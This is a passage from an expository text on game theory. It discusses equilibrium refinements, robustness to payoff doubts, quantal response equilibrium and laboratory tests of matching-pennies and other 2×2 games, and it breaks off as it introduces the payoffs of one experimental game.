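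### Slips that exist only in players' beliefs

Players can allow for mistakes even if nobody makes them. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) gives each player an ordered list of theories about what the others will do. A player ranks strategies by their expected payoffs under the first theory and uses later theories, in order, only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. The player considers one of an opponent's strategies infinitely more likely than another if it first gets positive probability earlier in the list. The less likely strategy has probability zero under the first theory, but the player still allows for it.

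In a two-player game, an equilibrium is perfect if and only if some such beliefs support it and every strategy of the opponent appears somewhere in each player's list. For the equilibrium to be proper, each player must also treat any strategy the opponent strictly prefers as infinitely more likely than a worse one. With more than two players, these results need further assumptions, because two players might disagree about what a third will do, or a player might think that the others' choices are linked.

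In Myerson's game, a player whose main theory is that the opponent will choose b is indifferent between a and b, since each earns 0. If the backup theory is that the opponent will choose c, the player prefers b, which would lose 7 where a would lose 9. With a last on the list of theories, the equilibrium in which both players choose b is therefore perfect. But the opponent strictly prefers a to c, so a list that respects preferences must put a before c, which breaks the tie in favour of a.

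Blume and colleagues prove that these lists are interchangeable with sequences of shrinking mistakes in finite games. Their account shows that perfection does not require players to make mistakes. But much depends on the order of the backup theories, and a player who sees the opponent do something unexpected needs a reason for preferring one explanation to another.

### Doubts about payoffs instead of slips

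Kajii and Morris (1997) report in *Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs* that the main criticism of refinements, made by David Kreps and others, is that they assume mistakes without explaining them. The explanation matters because it affects what players should expect next. If a chain store fought by accident, it will probably yield next time, but if it fought because it likes fighting, it will probably fight again.

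Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, replaced mistakes with doubts about payoffs. An outside analyst is almost sure of the payoffs but allows a small chance that they are quite different and that the players have private information about this. The analyst should hesitate to reject an equilibrium if strict equilibria of games with these doubts converge to it as the doubts vanish. Because the game stays the same while the doubts shrink, only Nash equilibria of the original game can qualify. The solution to the chain-store paradox instead kept a small doubt fixed and made the game longer.

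When the analyst allows any kind of doubt, every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies qualifies. Take the entry game, in which the incumbent threatens to fight. Suppose there is a tiny chance of unusual market conditions, in which the incumbent does better by fighting than by yielding and the entrant profits from entering even if the incumbent fights. Only the entrant knows the conditions. It is then in the incumbent's interest to fight if the entrant ever enters, because it infers from entry that conditions are unusual. In normal conditions the entrant therefore does better to stay out.

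This explanation requires the entrant to know more about the incumbent's payoffs than the incumbent does. That is possible, for example when the entrant has done better market research, but it is a strong assumption in most games. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore also considered a narrower kind of doubt, in which each player knows their own payoffs and learns nothing about anyone else's. The threat in the entry game then fails, because the incumbent knows that yielding is better.

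Other unreasonable equilibria remain even with these narrower doubts. In van Damme's example, suppose there is a small chance that player 1 is an unusual person who always wants to continue and go down. If the ordinary player 1 stops, player 2 knows that anyone who continues is the unusual type, and goes right. The ordinary player 1 is then better off stopping, which gives the equilibrium that both the tree and Myerson's ranking ruled out. The unusual player deviates twice for the same reason, whereas Selten's slips are independent.

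Very small changes in payoffs can also reverse perfection's rejection of an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues use a game with the same payoffs as Nash's example. If both players get a bonus when both choose b, the equilibrium at b becomes strict, however small the bonus is. In Myerson's game, a bonus of 0.01 at b or at c makes the equilibrium there strict. So all three Nash equilibria survive if small payoff changes are allowed, including the one that perfection rejected.

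In *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) asked which strategies remain if players are rational but might have wrong beliefs about each other's strategies. A common procedure is to delete every weakly dominated strategy, then do the same in the smaller game, and so on. In Myerson's game, this first deletes c, which b weakly dominates. Without c, a weakly dominates b, so only a remains.

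Dekel and Fudenberg show that only the first round of this procedure is safe when players have small doubts about one another's payoffs. Later rounds can delete only strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Players who know their own payoffs will avoid weakly dominated strategies, but they can't be certain that their opponents will, because an opponent might have unusual payoffs. Even a slight doubt can break a tie that weak dominance depends on, but a small enough doubt can't reverse a strict preference.

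So in Myerson's game, c is eliminated, while a and b remain. A player can reasonably choose b if they think an opponent with odd tastes might choose c. The weaker procedure also allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, although no Nash equilibrium of that game does.

### Surviving every small doubt

These results show that an equilibrium is hard to reject if we can choose the doubt that saves it. A stricter test is whether it survives every small doubt about the payoffs. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium with almost the same behavior. A nearby game has the same players and actions, and with probability close to 1, its payoffs are the original ones and every player knows their own payoffs.

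Even a strict equilibrium, which passes all the refinements above, can fail this test. Kajii and Morris's survey illustrates this with a version of an example Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A player should choose A only if the other chooses A with probability at least two thirds. Suppose the players' computers send messages back and forth until one gets lost, and each player sees only how many messages their own computer received. Suppose also that if player 1's computer receives exactly k messages, where k is some large number, player 1 wants to choose B whatever player 2 does. Otherwise the payoffs are those in the table.

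If player 2's count is next to k, player 2 can't tell whether player 1 received k messages or a neighbouring number. The chance that it was k is more than one third, so player 2 chooses B. Player 1 then has the same reason to choose B at the neighbouring counts, and repeating the argument shows that both players choose B whatever their counts. A larger k can make the original doubt as unlikely as one likes, but both players still choose B.

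Kajii and Morris use p-dominance, a condition from earlier work by Morris, Rafael Rob and Hyun Song Shin, to say when this cannot happen. Give each player i a probability pᵢ. An equilibrium in pure strategies is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player believes, with probability at least pᵢ, that all the others will play their equilibrium actions. If every pᵢ is 1, this is the same as Nash equilibrium, and if every pᵢ is 0, each player's action must be at least as good as any other whatever the others do.

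An equilibrium is robust if it is p-dominant for probabilities that sum to less than 1. In the table above, B is best if the other player chooses B with probability at least one third, so the two players' probabilities for the equilibrium at B sum to two thirds. For the equilibrium at A, they sum to four thirds.

The sum matters because of what players believe about each other's beliefs. Suppose the payoffs are very likely to be the original ones. If the sum is below 1, it is very likely that each player i believes this with probability at least pᵢ, that each believes with at least that probability that the others do, and so on without end. Players can then safely follow the equilibrium. If the sum is 1 or more, the players' information can be designed so that this chain of beliefs always fails at some level, however likely the original payoffs are.

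In almost all games with two players and two actions each, exactly one equilibrium is robust. If there are two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one is robust. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action.

Larger games may have no robust equilibrium. In Kajii and Morris's example, three players each choose heads, tails or a safe option worth a quarter of a point. Player 1 wants to differ from player 3, player 2 from player 1, and player 3 from player 2. A player who chooses heads or tails earns 1 if the two choices differ, −1 if they match and 0 if the other player chose the safe option. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play safe, and it is strict. But if player 1 might be committed to heads, a player 2 who thinks this likely will choose tails. A player 3 who expects that will choose heads,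 and an ordinary player 1 who expects heads from player 3 will choose tails. With the right private information, this chain continues until nobody plays safe.

The p-dominance condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Myerson's game shows. A player can be sure that a is best only if the other chooses a with probability at least two thirds, because the rest of the time the other might choose c. The two players' thresholds therefore again add up to four thirds. Yet doubt doesn't spread here as it does in Rubinstein's example. A player will choose b if they think the other is equally likely to choose a or c. But a player who expects b half the time and a otherwise will choose a, because a player who chooses a loses nothing when the other chooses b.

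A 2001 result by Takashi Ui covers this case. It applies to potential games, in which the change in a single function equals any player's gain from switching actions. If only one outcome maximizes this function, that outcome is robust to doubts about whether the other players are committed to particular actions. The two players in Myerson's game always get the same payoff, so that payoff is the function, and its maximum is at a. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) extends the approach to games whose players already have private information.

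Every strict equilibrium is robust if doubts about different players are independent, but not necessarily if they are correlated. Kajii and Morris's survey also shows that an equilibrium is perfect exactly when it is supported by some pattern of independent doubts in which each player has a small chance of being committed to each possible action, regardless of the payoffs. Selten's trembles are therefore equivalent to doubts of this kind.

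### Finding and checking refined equilibria

Checking whether an equilibrium is perfect is easy with two players, because we only need to check that neither uses a weakly dominated strategy. *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (2008) proves that the problem is NP-hard with three players, so no algorithm can always answer quickly unless P equals NP. Zhang and colleagues note that checking whether an equilibrium is proper is NP-hard even with two players. The 2008 paper suggests that the difficulty of checking perfection might count as a defect of the concept. That complaint is reasonable if the theory is supposed to describe how players reason, but less so if it describes where learning leads them.

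A proper equilibrium always exists, so finding one is a different problem. For games written as payoff tables, it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. No fast general method is known for either, even with two players.

Game trees seemed harder because the standard construction ranks complete plans, and a player with 30 separate yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion of them. Zhang and colleagues showed in February 2026 that the ranking can be done without listing every plan. In the simplest case, they sort the 30 decisions by how much the player would lose by getting each one wrong, and make the more damaging errors less likely. They prove that some probability distribution over all the plans produces these error rates and obeys Myerson's ranking.

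Finding a proper equilibrium of the table that a tree generates is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of the tree. The same is not true of all games with compact descriptions. If linear constraints define the available strategies, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players, although finding a Nash equilibrium is not believed to be. For potential games, *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that finding a proper equilibrium belongs to the class of problems that step-by-step improvement can solve, though the number of steps may be very large.

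There are fast methods for computing proper equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as in poker. Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen found one for proper equilibria of the payoff table in 2008. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, November 2026) added one for the version that ranks actions separately at each decision in the game tree.

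The two versions can give different results. In Blume and Meier's example, a single player can take 1 immediately or move on to a choice between 1 and 0. Ranking whole plans permits moving on, but ranking separate actions does not, because the player might later choose 0 by mistake.

As mistakes vanish in the same example, the probability of moving on approaches zero, and so does the probability of moving on and then choosing well. Solving the game with very small mistakes and rounding off would give zero for both, which doesn't show what the player would do at the later choice. But the second probability divided by the first approaches 1, so the player would choose well. Ganzfried's algorithm calculates such ratios before letting the mistakes vanish, which gives exact probabilities even for decisions the players never expect to face.

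## Unequal matching pennies: quantal response equilibrium

Refinements choose among Nash equilibria, so they cannot explain behavior when a game has only one and people don't play it. Matching pennies is such a game. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In the version below, which Goeree and colleagues use in their 2018 primer, Row wants to match and earns much more for matching at the top left than at the bottom right.

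| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Column chooses Right with probability r, Row expects 10 − 9r from Top and 1 + r from Bottom, so Top is better when r is below 0.9. If Row chooses Top with probability t, Column expects 2 − t from Left and 1 + t from Right, so Right is better when t is above 0.5. In every cell, one player would gain by switching, so in a Nash equilibrium both must mix, which requires each to be indifferent. Column therefore chooses Right 90% of the time, and Row chooses Top half the time.

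In the Nash equilibrium, Row's payoff of 10 affects only what Column does. If it fell to 2, Column would go right half the time, and Row would still choose Top half the time, because Row's probabilities have to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs are the same in both games. Allowing for mistakes whose probability goes to zero makes no difference, because the equilibrium already gives every action a positive probability and is therefore perfect and proper.

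### Row's large payoff in the laboratory

Most people would expect a payoff of 10 to attract Row to Top. Jack Ochs tested this in 1995 with three games, in which X was 1, 4 or 9. Row earned X for Top/Left, 1 for Bottom/Right and 0 otherwise, and Column earned 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Subtracting a point from every payoff in the table gives the game with X = 9 and doesn't change either player's incentives. In Nash equilibrium, Column plays Right 50%, 80% and 90% of the time in the three games, and Row plays Top half the time in all of them.

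Sixteen subjects played each game for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role and meeting a randomly chosen opponent each round. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports that Row players chose Top more often when X was larger. Economists call this an own-payoff effect.

Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber published another test in 2000, with money payoffs. In their main game, Row earned 90 cents for Top/Left and 10 cents for Bottom/Right, and Column earned 10 cents for a mismatch. This is Ochs's game with X = 9, counted in units of ten cents. In six sessions of 12 subjects, Row chose Top between 61% and 68% of the time, with an average of 64%. Column chose Right 77% of the time on average, below the Nash equilibrium frequency of 90%. When Row's payoff for Top/Left was 40 cents instead of 90, the average for Top was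 55%, but there were only two such sessions, with averages of 46% and 64%.

### Payoffs plus noise

McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) took the idea of noisy choice from psychologists who had asked people which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People made more errors when the two were closer in strength. In a game, expected payoffs take the place of brightness or loudness.

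Suppose a player expects a payoff of π_j from each action j. The player perceives this payoff as π_j + ε_j/λ, where ε_j is a random disturbance, and chooses the action with the highest perceived payoff. The disturbance could be an error in working out the payoff. It could also be a passing preference that only the player knows about, in which case the player isn't making a mistake. The higher the precision, λ, the less the disturbances matter.

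A quantal response function gives the probability of each action for any list of expected payoffs. If the disturbances are independent draws from a distribution that statisticians call extreme value, the function is the logit formula:

P(j) = exp(λπ_j) / Σ_k exp(λπ_k).

A player with two actions chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)), where Δ is the first action's expected payoff minus the second's. When λ = 1, the player chooses the better action 73% of the time if its expected payoff is 1 point higher, 88% if it is 2 points higher, and 99% if it is 5 points higher. If the two actions have the same expected payoff, the player chooses each half the time.

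In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player's choice probabilities are quantal responses to that player's expected payoffs, given the other players' choice probabilities. Players' beliefs about one another's play are therefore correct. Because the response functions are continuous, Nash's fixed-point argument shows that an equilibrium always exists.

If λ is zero, every term in the logit formula equals 1, so a player with n actions chooses each with probability 1/n. If an action's expected payoff stays at least d > 0 below that of the best action as λ grows, the player is at most exp(−λd) times as likely to choose it as the best action, and this ratio goes to zero. Any limit of logit equilibria as λ goes to infinity is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

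### Solving the game

In the game above, Top pays Row 9 − 10r more than Bottom, and Right pays Column 2t − 1 more than Left. In a logit equilibrium with λ = 1,

t = 1/(1 + exp(−(9 − 10r))) and r = 1/(1 + exp(−(2t − 1))).

No algebraic formula solves these equations, but we can solve them by repeated substitution. We start with t = 0.5, work out Column's response, then Row's response to that, and so on.

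| Step | Top (t) | Column's response, Right (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.694 |
| 4 | 0.887 | 0.684 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.688 |
| Limit | 0.894 | 0.687 |

Row therefore chooses Top about 89% of the time, and Column chooses Right about 69% of the time. At these probabilities, Top gives Row 2.13 more points than Bottom, and Right gives Column 0.79 more points than Left.

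The own-payoff effect appears because noisy players favor an action only if it pays more. In the Nash equilibrium, Column is indifferent yet goes right nine times in ten. An indifferent quantal responder would go right half the time. Column goes right more often than that only if Right pays more, which requires Row to choose Top more than half the time.

Here are the logit equilibria for other values of λ:

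| λ | Top | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Infinity | 0.50 | 0.90 |

As precision increases, Row's probability of choosing Top first rises and then falls. At low precision, Row already responds to the payoff of 10, while Column, whose payoffs differ by only 1 point, still chooses almost at random. At higher precision, Column responds too, which removes most of Row's incentive to choose Top.

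These equilibria differ from Nash in the same direction as the experimental results, but by too much. In the cash experiment, Column went right 77% of the time. With payoffs counted in units of ten cents, λ = 1.6 reproduces that figure, but Row would then choose Top 88% of the time instead of the observed 64%. Goeree and colleagues found that the logit model also exaggerates the own-payoff effect in Ochs's data.

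### Adding risk aversion

Players might value 90 cents at less than nine times the value of 10 cents. Goeree and colleagues modeled this with the utility function x^(1−a), where x is the money payoff and a measures risk aversion. If a is 0.43, 90 cents is worth only 3.5 times as much as 10 cents. Row is then indifferent when Column goes right 78% of the time, which is close to how often Column players actually did.

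Risk aversion alone can't produce the own-payoff effect. Column's payoff takes only two values, so Column's attitude to risk doesn't matter, and Row must still choose Top half the time to keep Column indifferent. Explaining the data takes both noise and risk aversion. With both in the model, Goeree and colleagues estimated the risk-aversion parameter a at 0.42 for Ochs's games, 0.43 for the 2000 games and 0.44 for a new game of their own. Ochs had paid subjects in lottery tickets, which in theory makes people act as if they were indifferent to risk, but the estimate of 0.42 suggests that it didn't.

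The new game gave each player a safe action and a risky one. Payoffs are in cents.

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Top (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Bottom (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses Top and Column chooses Right with probability 0.53 each. If players care only about expected money, noise cannot push the probability of Right below one half. If Column chose Right less than half the time, Bottom would pay Row more, so Row would choose Top less than half the time. But then Right would pay Column more, so Column would choose Right more than half the time, a contradiction.

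In the experiment, Column went right only 35% of the time, and Left was the more common choice in all six sessions. Noise alone therefore cannot explain Column's choices. Adding risk aversion fits the data better because it makes Column go right less often. The same subjects also made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery with the same four amounts as prizes. Those choices gave an estimate of a = 0.31, and a QRE with that value came close to what the subjects did in the game. The lotteries involved no opponent, which makes risk aversion a more convincing explanation.

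### Disturbances that can explain anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the disturbances can have any distribution with a mean of zero, QRE can fit any choice probabilities that are all positive, in any game written as a payoff table.

If Row chooses Top only 10% of the time in the first game and Column goes right only 20% of the time, Row seems to be playing very poorly. Top pays Row 8.2 on average and Bottom pays 1.2, so Row gives up an average of 7 points whenever it chooses Bottom, which is 90% of the time.

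Now suppose Top has no disturbance and Bottom has a mean-zero disturbance of +8 with probability 0.9 and −72 with probability 0.1. With probability 0.9, Row perceives Bottom as worth 9.2 and chooses it, so Column expects 1.9 from Left and 1.1 from Right. If Right also has a mean-zero disturbance, +1 with probability 0.2 and −0.25 with probability 0.8, Column chooses Right 20% of the time. Each player makes quantal responses to correct beliefs, so this is a QRE.

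Requiring every action's disturbance to have the same distribution doesn't help unless the disturbances are also independent. For example, Top's disturbance could be drawn uniformly from −40 to 40, and Bottom's could be 8 more than Top's, minus 80 if that sum exceeds 40. Both disturbances are then uniform over this range, but Bottom's is 8 higher than Top's 90% of the time and 72 lower otherwise. Row again chooses Bottom nine times in ten.

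Haile and colleagues criticized fitting QRE to one game at a time and treating a close fit as support, because the fit may be due entirely to the assumptions about disturbances. They did not conclude that QRE is a bad theory.

### What independent and identical disturbances rule out

Goeree and colleagues reply in their primer that nearly all applications assume independent and identically distributed disturbances, as economists do when they use logit to study individual choices. Under this assumption, a player chooses equally good actions equally often and better actions more often than worse ones.

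In the first game, Column therefore goes right more than half the time only if Row chooses Top more than half the time, and Row does that only if Column goes right less than 90% of the time. If Row chose Top less than half the time, Column would go right less than half the time, but Row would then choose Top more than half the time, a contradiction. So in every QRE with such disturbances, the probability of Top is above 0.5 and the probability of Right is between 0.5 and 0.9. That region covers one fifth of all possible pairs of probabilities and excludes the example above, where the probability of Top is 0.1 and that of Right is 0.2.

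For games in general, Goeree and colleagues report that QRE can cover at most 1/K! of the possible outcomes, where K is the number of actions a player has and K! is the number of orders in which they can be ranked. This is because the actions' probabilities must have the same ranking as their payoffs. The limit is 1/2 with two actions, 1/6 with three and 1/24 with four.

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) dropped the disturbances and made assumptions directly about the response functions. A regular response function gives every action a positive probability, varies continuously with expected payoffs, makes an action more likely if its own payoff rises while the others stay the same, and makes better actions more likely than worse ones. They call the original model, with explicit disturbances, structural QRE.

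This reply shows that QRE as economists use it can fail a test, as it did in the game with safe and risky actions. The proof that Right must be played with probability at least 0.5 did not assume a particular distribution, so no value of λ can make QRE fit the data if players care only about expected money.

The results from the 90-cent game are less clear. All six sessions fall in the permitted region, with Top above 0.5 and Right below 0.9. Given the other players' choices, Top paid Row about 13 cents more than Bottom, and Row chose it 64% of the time. Right paid Column only about 3 cents more than Left, yet Column chose it 77% of the time. If both roles share one response function that depends only on the difference in expected money, Row should have chosen Top more often than Column chose Right. So regular QRE fits these averages only if Row and Column players respond differently to the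 same incentive, even though the experimenters assigned roles at random. Risk aversion explains the averages better, since it reduces Row's gain from choosing Top.

Comparing games is a stronger test, but it requires an assumption about how noise changes from one game to another. Haile and colleagues point out that even the third assumption of regular QRE, that raising an action's payoff makes a player more likely to choose it, holds in the structural model only if the disturbances keep the same distribution when payoffs change. One of several tests they derive under that condition uses games in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. If the experimenter removes one of the first player's options, that player must be at least as likely as before to choose each remaining option.

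Haile and colleagues also found that most studies with several treatments estimated a separate λ for each one. Goeree and colleagues tested a fixed distribution in their work on auctions and rejected it. I think calling the dispute a draw would be unfair to both sides, because they are answering different questions. A close fit in a single two-by-two game is weak evidence for QRE, but QRE with assumptions held fixed across several games makes predictions that the data could contradict.

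### Units, duplicates and the meaning of λ

The logit formula multiplies every payoff by λ, so doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. This is harmless when only the units change, since a λ of 1 per dollar is a λ of 0.01 per cent. But it also implies that larger stakes should make play more precise, and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found no sign of this. In one of their games, Row earned 90 or 10 cents for a match and Column earned 40 for a mismatch. In another, Row's payoffs were four times as large. With a λ of 1 per ten cents, logit predicts that Top should rise from 69% to 74% and Right from 82% to 87%. Over four sessions of each game, Top averaged 63% in the first game and 59% in the second, while Right stayed at about 75%. Goeree and colleagues found that adding risk aversion to the model almost eliminates the predicted effect of the larger stakes.

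A rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 has the opposite weakness. It makes each action's probability proportional to its payoff, so the probabilities stay the same if all payoffs double but change if a constant is added to them. A player choosing between payoffs of 1 and 2 picks the better action two thirds of the time. If both payoffs rise by 10, that probability drops to 52%. Under Luce's rule, Ochs's game and the game in the table at the start of this section would have different equilibria, although their payoffs differ only by one point in every cell.

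Logit's predictions also depend on how the theorist lists the actions. Suppose Row can choose Top by pressing either of two identical buttons. The Nash prediction doesn't change, but logit treats the buttons as separate actions with separate disturbances. At λ = 0.1, the total probability of Top rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and at λ = 1 it rises from 0.89 to 0.93. QRE therefore violates Brandl and Brandt's requirement that an exact duplicate of an action make no real difference.

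The natural fix is to give both buttons the same disturbance, since they are the same action. But then the disturbances are no longer independent, and independence was part of what kept QRE from being able to fit any data. So the theorist has to decide which actions are similar before seeing the data.

The estimates of λ also vary a great deal. For the three sets of matching pennies games, Goeree and colleagues estimated the noise, 1/λ, at 0.010, 0.042 and 0.150, although risk aversion hardly varied. They suspect that differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures are responsible. Estimates of λ also tend to rise as subjects gain experience, so a value from one experiment is a poor guide to the next.

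### When the noise vanishes

As λ goes to infinity, logit equilibria approach only some of a game's Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game, a continuous path of logit equilibria leads from random choice at λ = 0 to exactly one Nash equilibrium, which the logit model selects.

In Myerson's three-by-three game, logit rules out the equilibrium in which both players choose b. Near that equilibrium, a earns almost as much as b, so logit players would choose a almost as often as b instead of almost never. The equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect but not proper.

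The limit of logit equilibria can also include a weakly dominated strategy, which trembling-hand perfection rules out. McKelvey and Palfrey gave an example in 1995, and a game in *Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2018) shows how this happens.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for Column, and Top is better for Row if there is any chance that Column goes right. The only perfect equilibrium is therefore Top and Left. In a logit equilibrium, Row's expected loss from Bottom is twice the probability that Column goes right. At λ = 5, Column makes this mistake less than once in 20,000 games, so Row loses less than 0.0001 points by choosing Bottom and chooses Top 50.01% of the time. As λ grows, Row becomes more sensitive to losses, but the probability of Column's mistake falls much faster, so in the limit Row chooses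 Bottom, a weakly dominated action, half the time.

Selten's players always respond to a loss, however small, while logit players ignore a loss that is small enough. Logit seems to describe people better here, because experimenters regularly see subjects choose weakly dominated actions.

Velez and Brown use this evidence to argue for a different refinement. They call behavior weakly payoff monotone if players choose one action more often than another only when it has a higher expected payoff. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that such behavior can approach. If players' choices always satisfy this condition and converge to a Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium must be empirical. Every proper equilibrium is empirical, so an empirical equilibrium always exists.

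In the game above, Column always chooses Left in an empirical equilibrium, and Row can choose Top with any probability from one half to one. The definition rules out Row choosing Bottom more often than Top, since Bottom never gives Row a higher payoff.

In Myerson's game, the equilibrium at b is an empirical equilibrium. It needs accidental c's to be at least half as common as accidental a's, and payoff monotonicity allows them to be as common. If the payoff of −9 were −8, b would be better than a only if accidental c's were more common than accidental a's. Payoff monotonicity rules that out, so the equilibrium would fail. Velez and Brown don't expect behavior to change abruptly at that threshold, but they think it reasonable that players would be more likely to settle on b when they would lose more from a mistaken c. Properness rejects b whatever the size of that loss.

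Velez and Brown prove that regular QRE can approach every empirical equilibrium, even if players become perfect maximizers in the limit. But whenever some player has at least three actions, there are payoffs for which structural QRE with independent and identically distributed disturbances misses at least one empirical equilibrium. A player's choices could therefore move towards a Nash equilibrium without the estimated λ going to infinity.

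### Computing QRE

Substituting back and forth solved the matching pennies game at λ = 1, but it fails at λ = 2 because each player reacts so strongly to the other's last move that the steps overshoot and never settle. Moving t only halfway to each new value fixes this.

Larger games can have several QRE at the same λ. A common method for computing QRE starts from random choice at λ = 0, raises λ a little at a time, and uses each solution as the starting point for the next. To estimate λ from an experiment, researchers compute the equilibrium at different values of λ and choose the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, can do these calculations. *Doing statistical game theory*, a guide to using Gambit, begins with Ochs's game.

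Researchers who train several learning programs together have no fast general method for finding Nash equilibria, which has made noisy equilibria attractive to them. A logit player can be described without any payoff disturbances, as someone who maximizes expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of their mixed strategy. Entropy measures how evenly the strategy spreads its probabilities. Designers of learning algorithms often add the same entropy term to keep a program from committing to one action too early.

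Eric Mazumdar and colleagues added risk aversion to this model in 2025. In a risk-averse QRE, each player imagines that an adversary can shift the other players' probabilities away from their true values, but pays a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. The player chooses the mixed strategy that does best against this adversary, with a bonus for entropy. In one version, if u is what the mixed strategy earns against a given action of the opponent, the player maximizes

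−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)],

plus the entropy bonus, where E is the average over the opponent's actions. When τ is near zero, this is ordinary expected payoff. When τ is very large, only the worst case matters.

The laboratory subjects were risk-averse in a different way. In the first game, a Row player who cared only about the worst case, and had no entropy bonus, would choose Top 10% of the time, because this earns 1.9 on average whatever Column does. The subjects in the 90-cent game chose Top 64% of the time. So this equilibrium is more useful for designing cautious players than for predicting how people play.

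Mazumdar and colleagues showed that simple learning rules can compute a risk-averse QRE efficiently if players are noisy and risk-averse enough. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) applied risk-averse QRE to games with many linked stages, where a program has to estimate the payoffs at each stage as it learns. A tiny error in an estimate can lead to a completely different Nash equilibrium, but they proved that a risk-averse QRE changes at most in proportion to the error. In tests on coordination tasks, their programs did about as well as Nash-based ones with the partners they had trained with, and much better with unfamiliar partners.

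## Twelve two-by-two games: rival theories tested on the same data

QRE predicts play in unequal matching pennies better than Nash equilibrium does, but Nash equilibrium predicts poorly there. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) tested both against three other theories on twelve games with two players and two actions per player. Every game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players mix.

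The subjects were 864 students in Bonn, divided into 108 separate groups of eight. Each student played one game 200 times in a fixed role, against opponents drawn at random from the four group members in the other role, and learned after every round what the opponent had chosen. Twelve groups played each of the six constant-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and six groups played each of the other six games.

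Selten and Chmura made each of the other six games from a constant-sum game by adding a fixed amount to player 1's payoffs when player 2 goes right and to player 2's payoffs when player 1 goes up. This doesn't change what either player gains by switching, so Nash equilibrium and logit QRE predict the same play in both games of a pair. But each player can now do the other a favor, player 1 by going up and player 2 by going right. Both did so more often in game 7 than in its partner, game 1. Player 1 went up 14% of the time rather than 8%, and player 2 went left 56% of the time rather than 69%. In five of the six pairs, player 1 went up more often in the game with the added payoffs. Subjects in a pilot study had also reported trying to cooperate.

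For each game, a theory predicts the probabilities of up and left. Selten and Chmura squared the error in each prediction, added the two squares, and averaged the sums over groups and then over games. Even a perfect theory would have some error, because groups playing the same game differ.

### Small samples and regrets

Logit QRE has one free parameter, λ. Selten and Chmura fitted a single value to all twelve games, because fitting a separate λ to each game would use one parameter to predict only two numbers.

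In action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls seven past choices by opponents and plays the best response to them, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Players calculate perfectly, but they can still make mistakes because seven choices may not reflect how opponents usually play. The sample size came from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, which estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items.

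Payoff sampling assumes that players know even less. They don't need to know the payoff table, or even that their results depend on other people. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, describe a newcomer to a town who tries each route to work once and then sticks with the fastest. In equilibrium, the share of newcomers who settle on each action equals the share of the population already using it.

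Such players can end up choosing dominated strategies. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each have two books, worth 1 point apiece to their owner and 3 to the other person, and each decides how many to give away. The giver always loses a point per book. Yet in one equilibrium 28% of people give one book and 20% give both, because some of them tried giving when their partner happened to be generous. This kind of equilibrium doesn't explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though, because in a game with only two actions it always gives a strictly dominated action probability zero.

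Impulse balance equilibrium is based on regret. After each round, a player who would have earned more from the other action feels an impulse towards it, equal to the payoff missed. Losses, meaning any shortfall below what the player could have guaranteed by always choosing the same action, count double. In equilibrium, each player's average impulses in the two directions are equal.

### Game 1 under two of the rules

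Game 1 has these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

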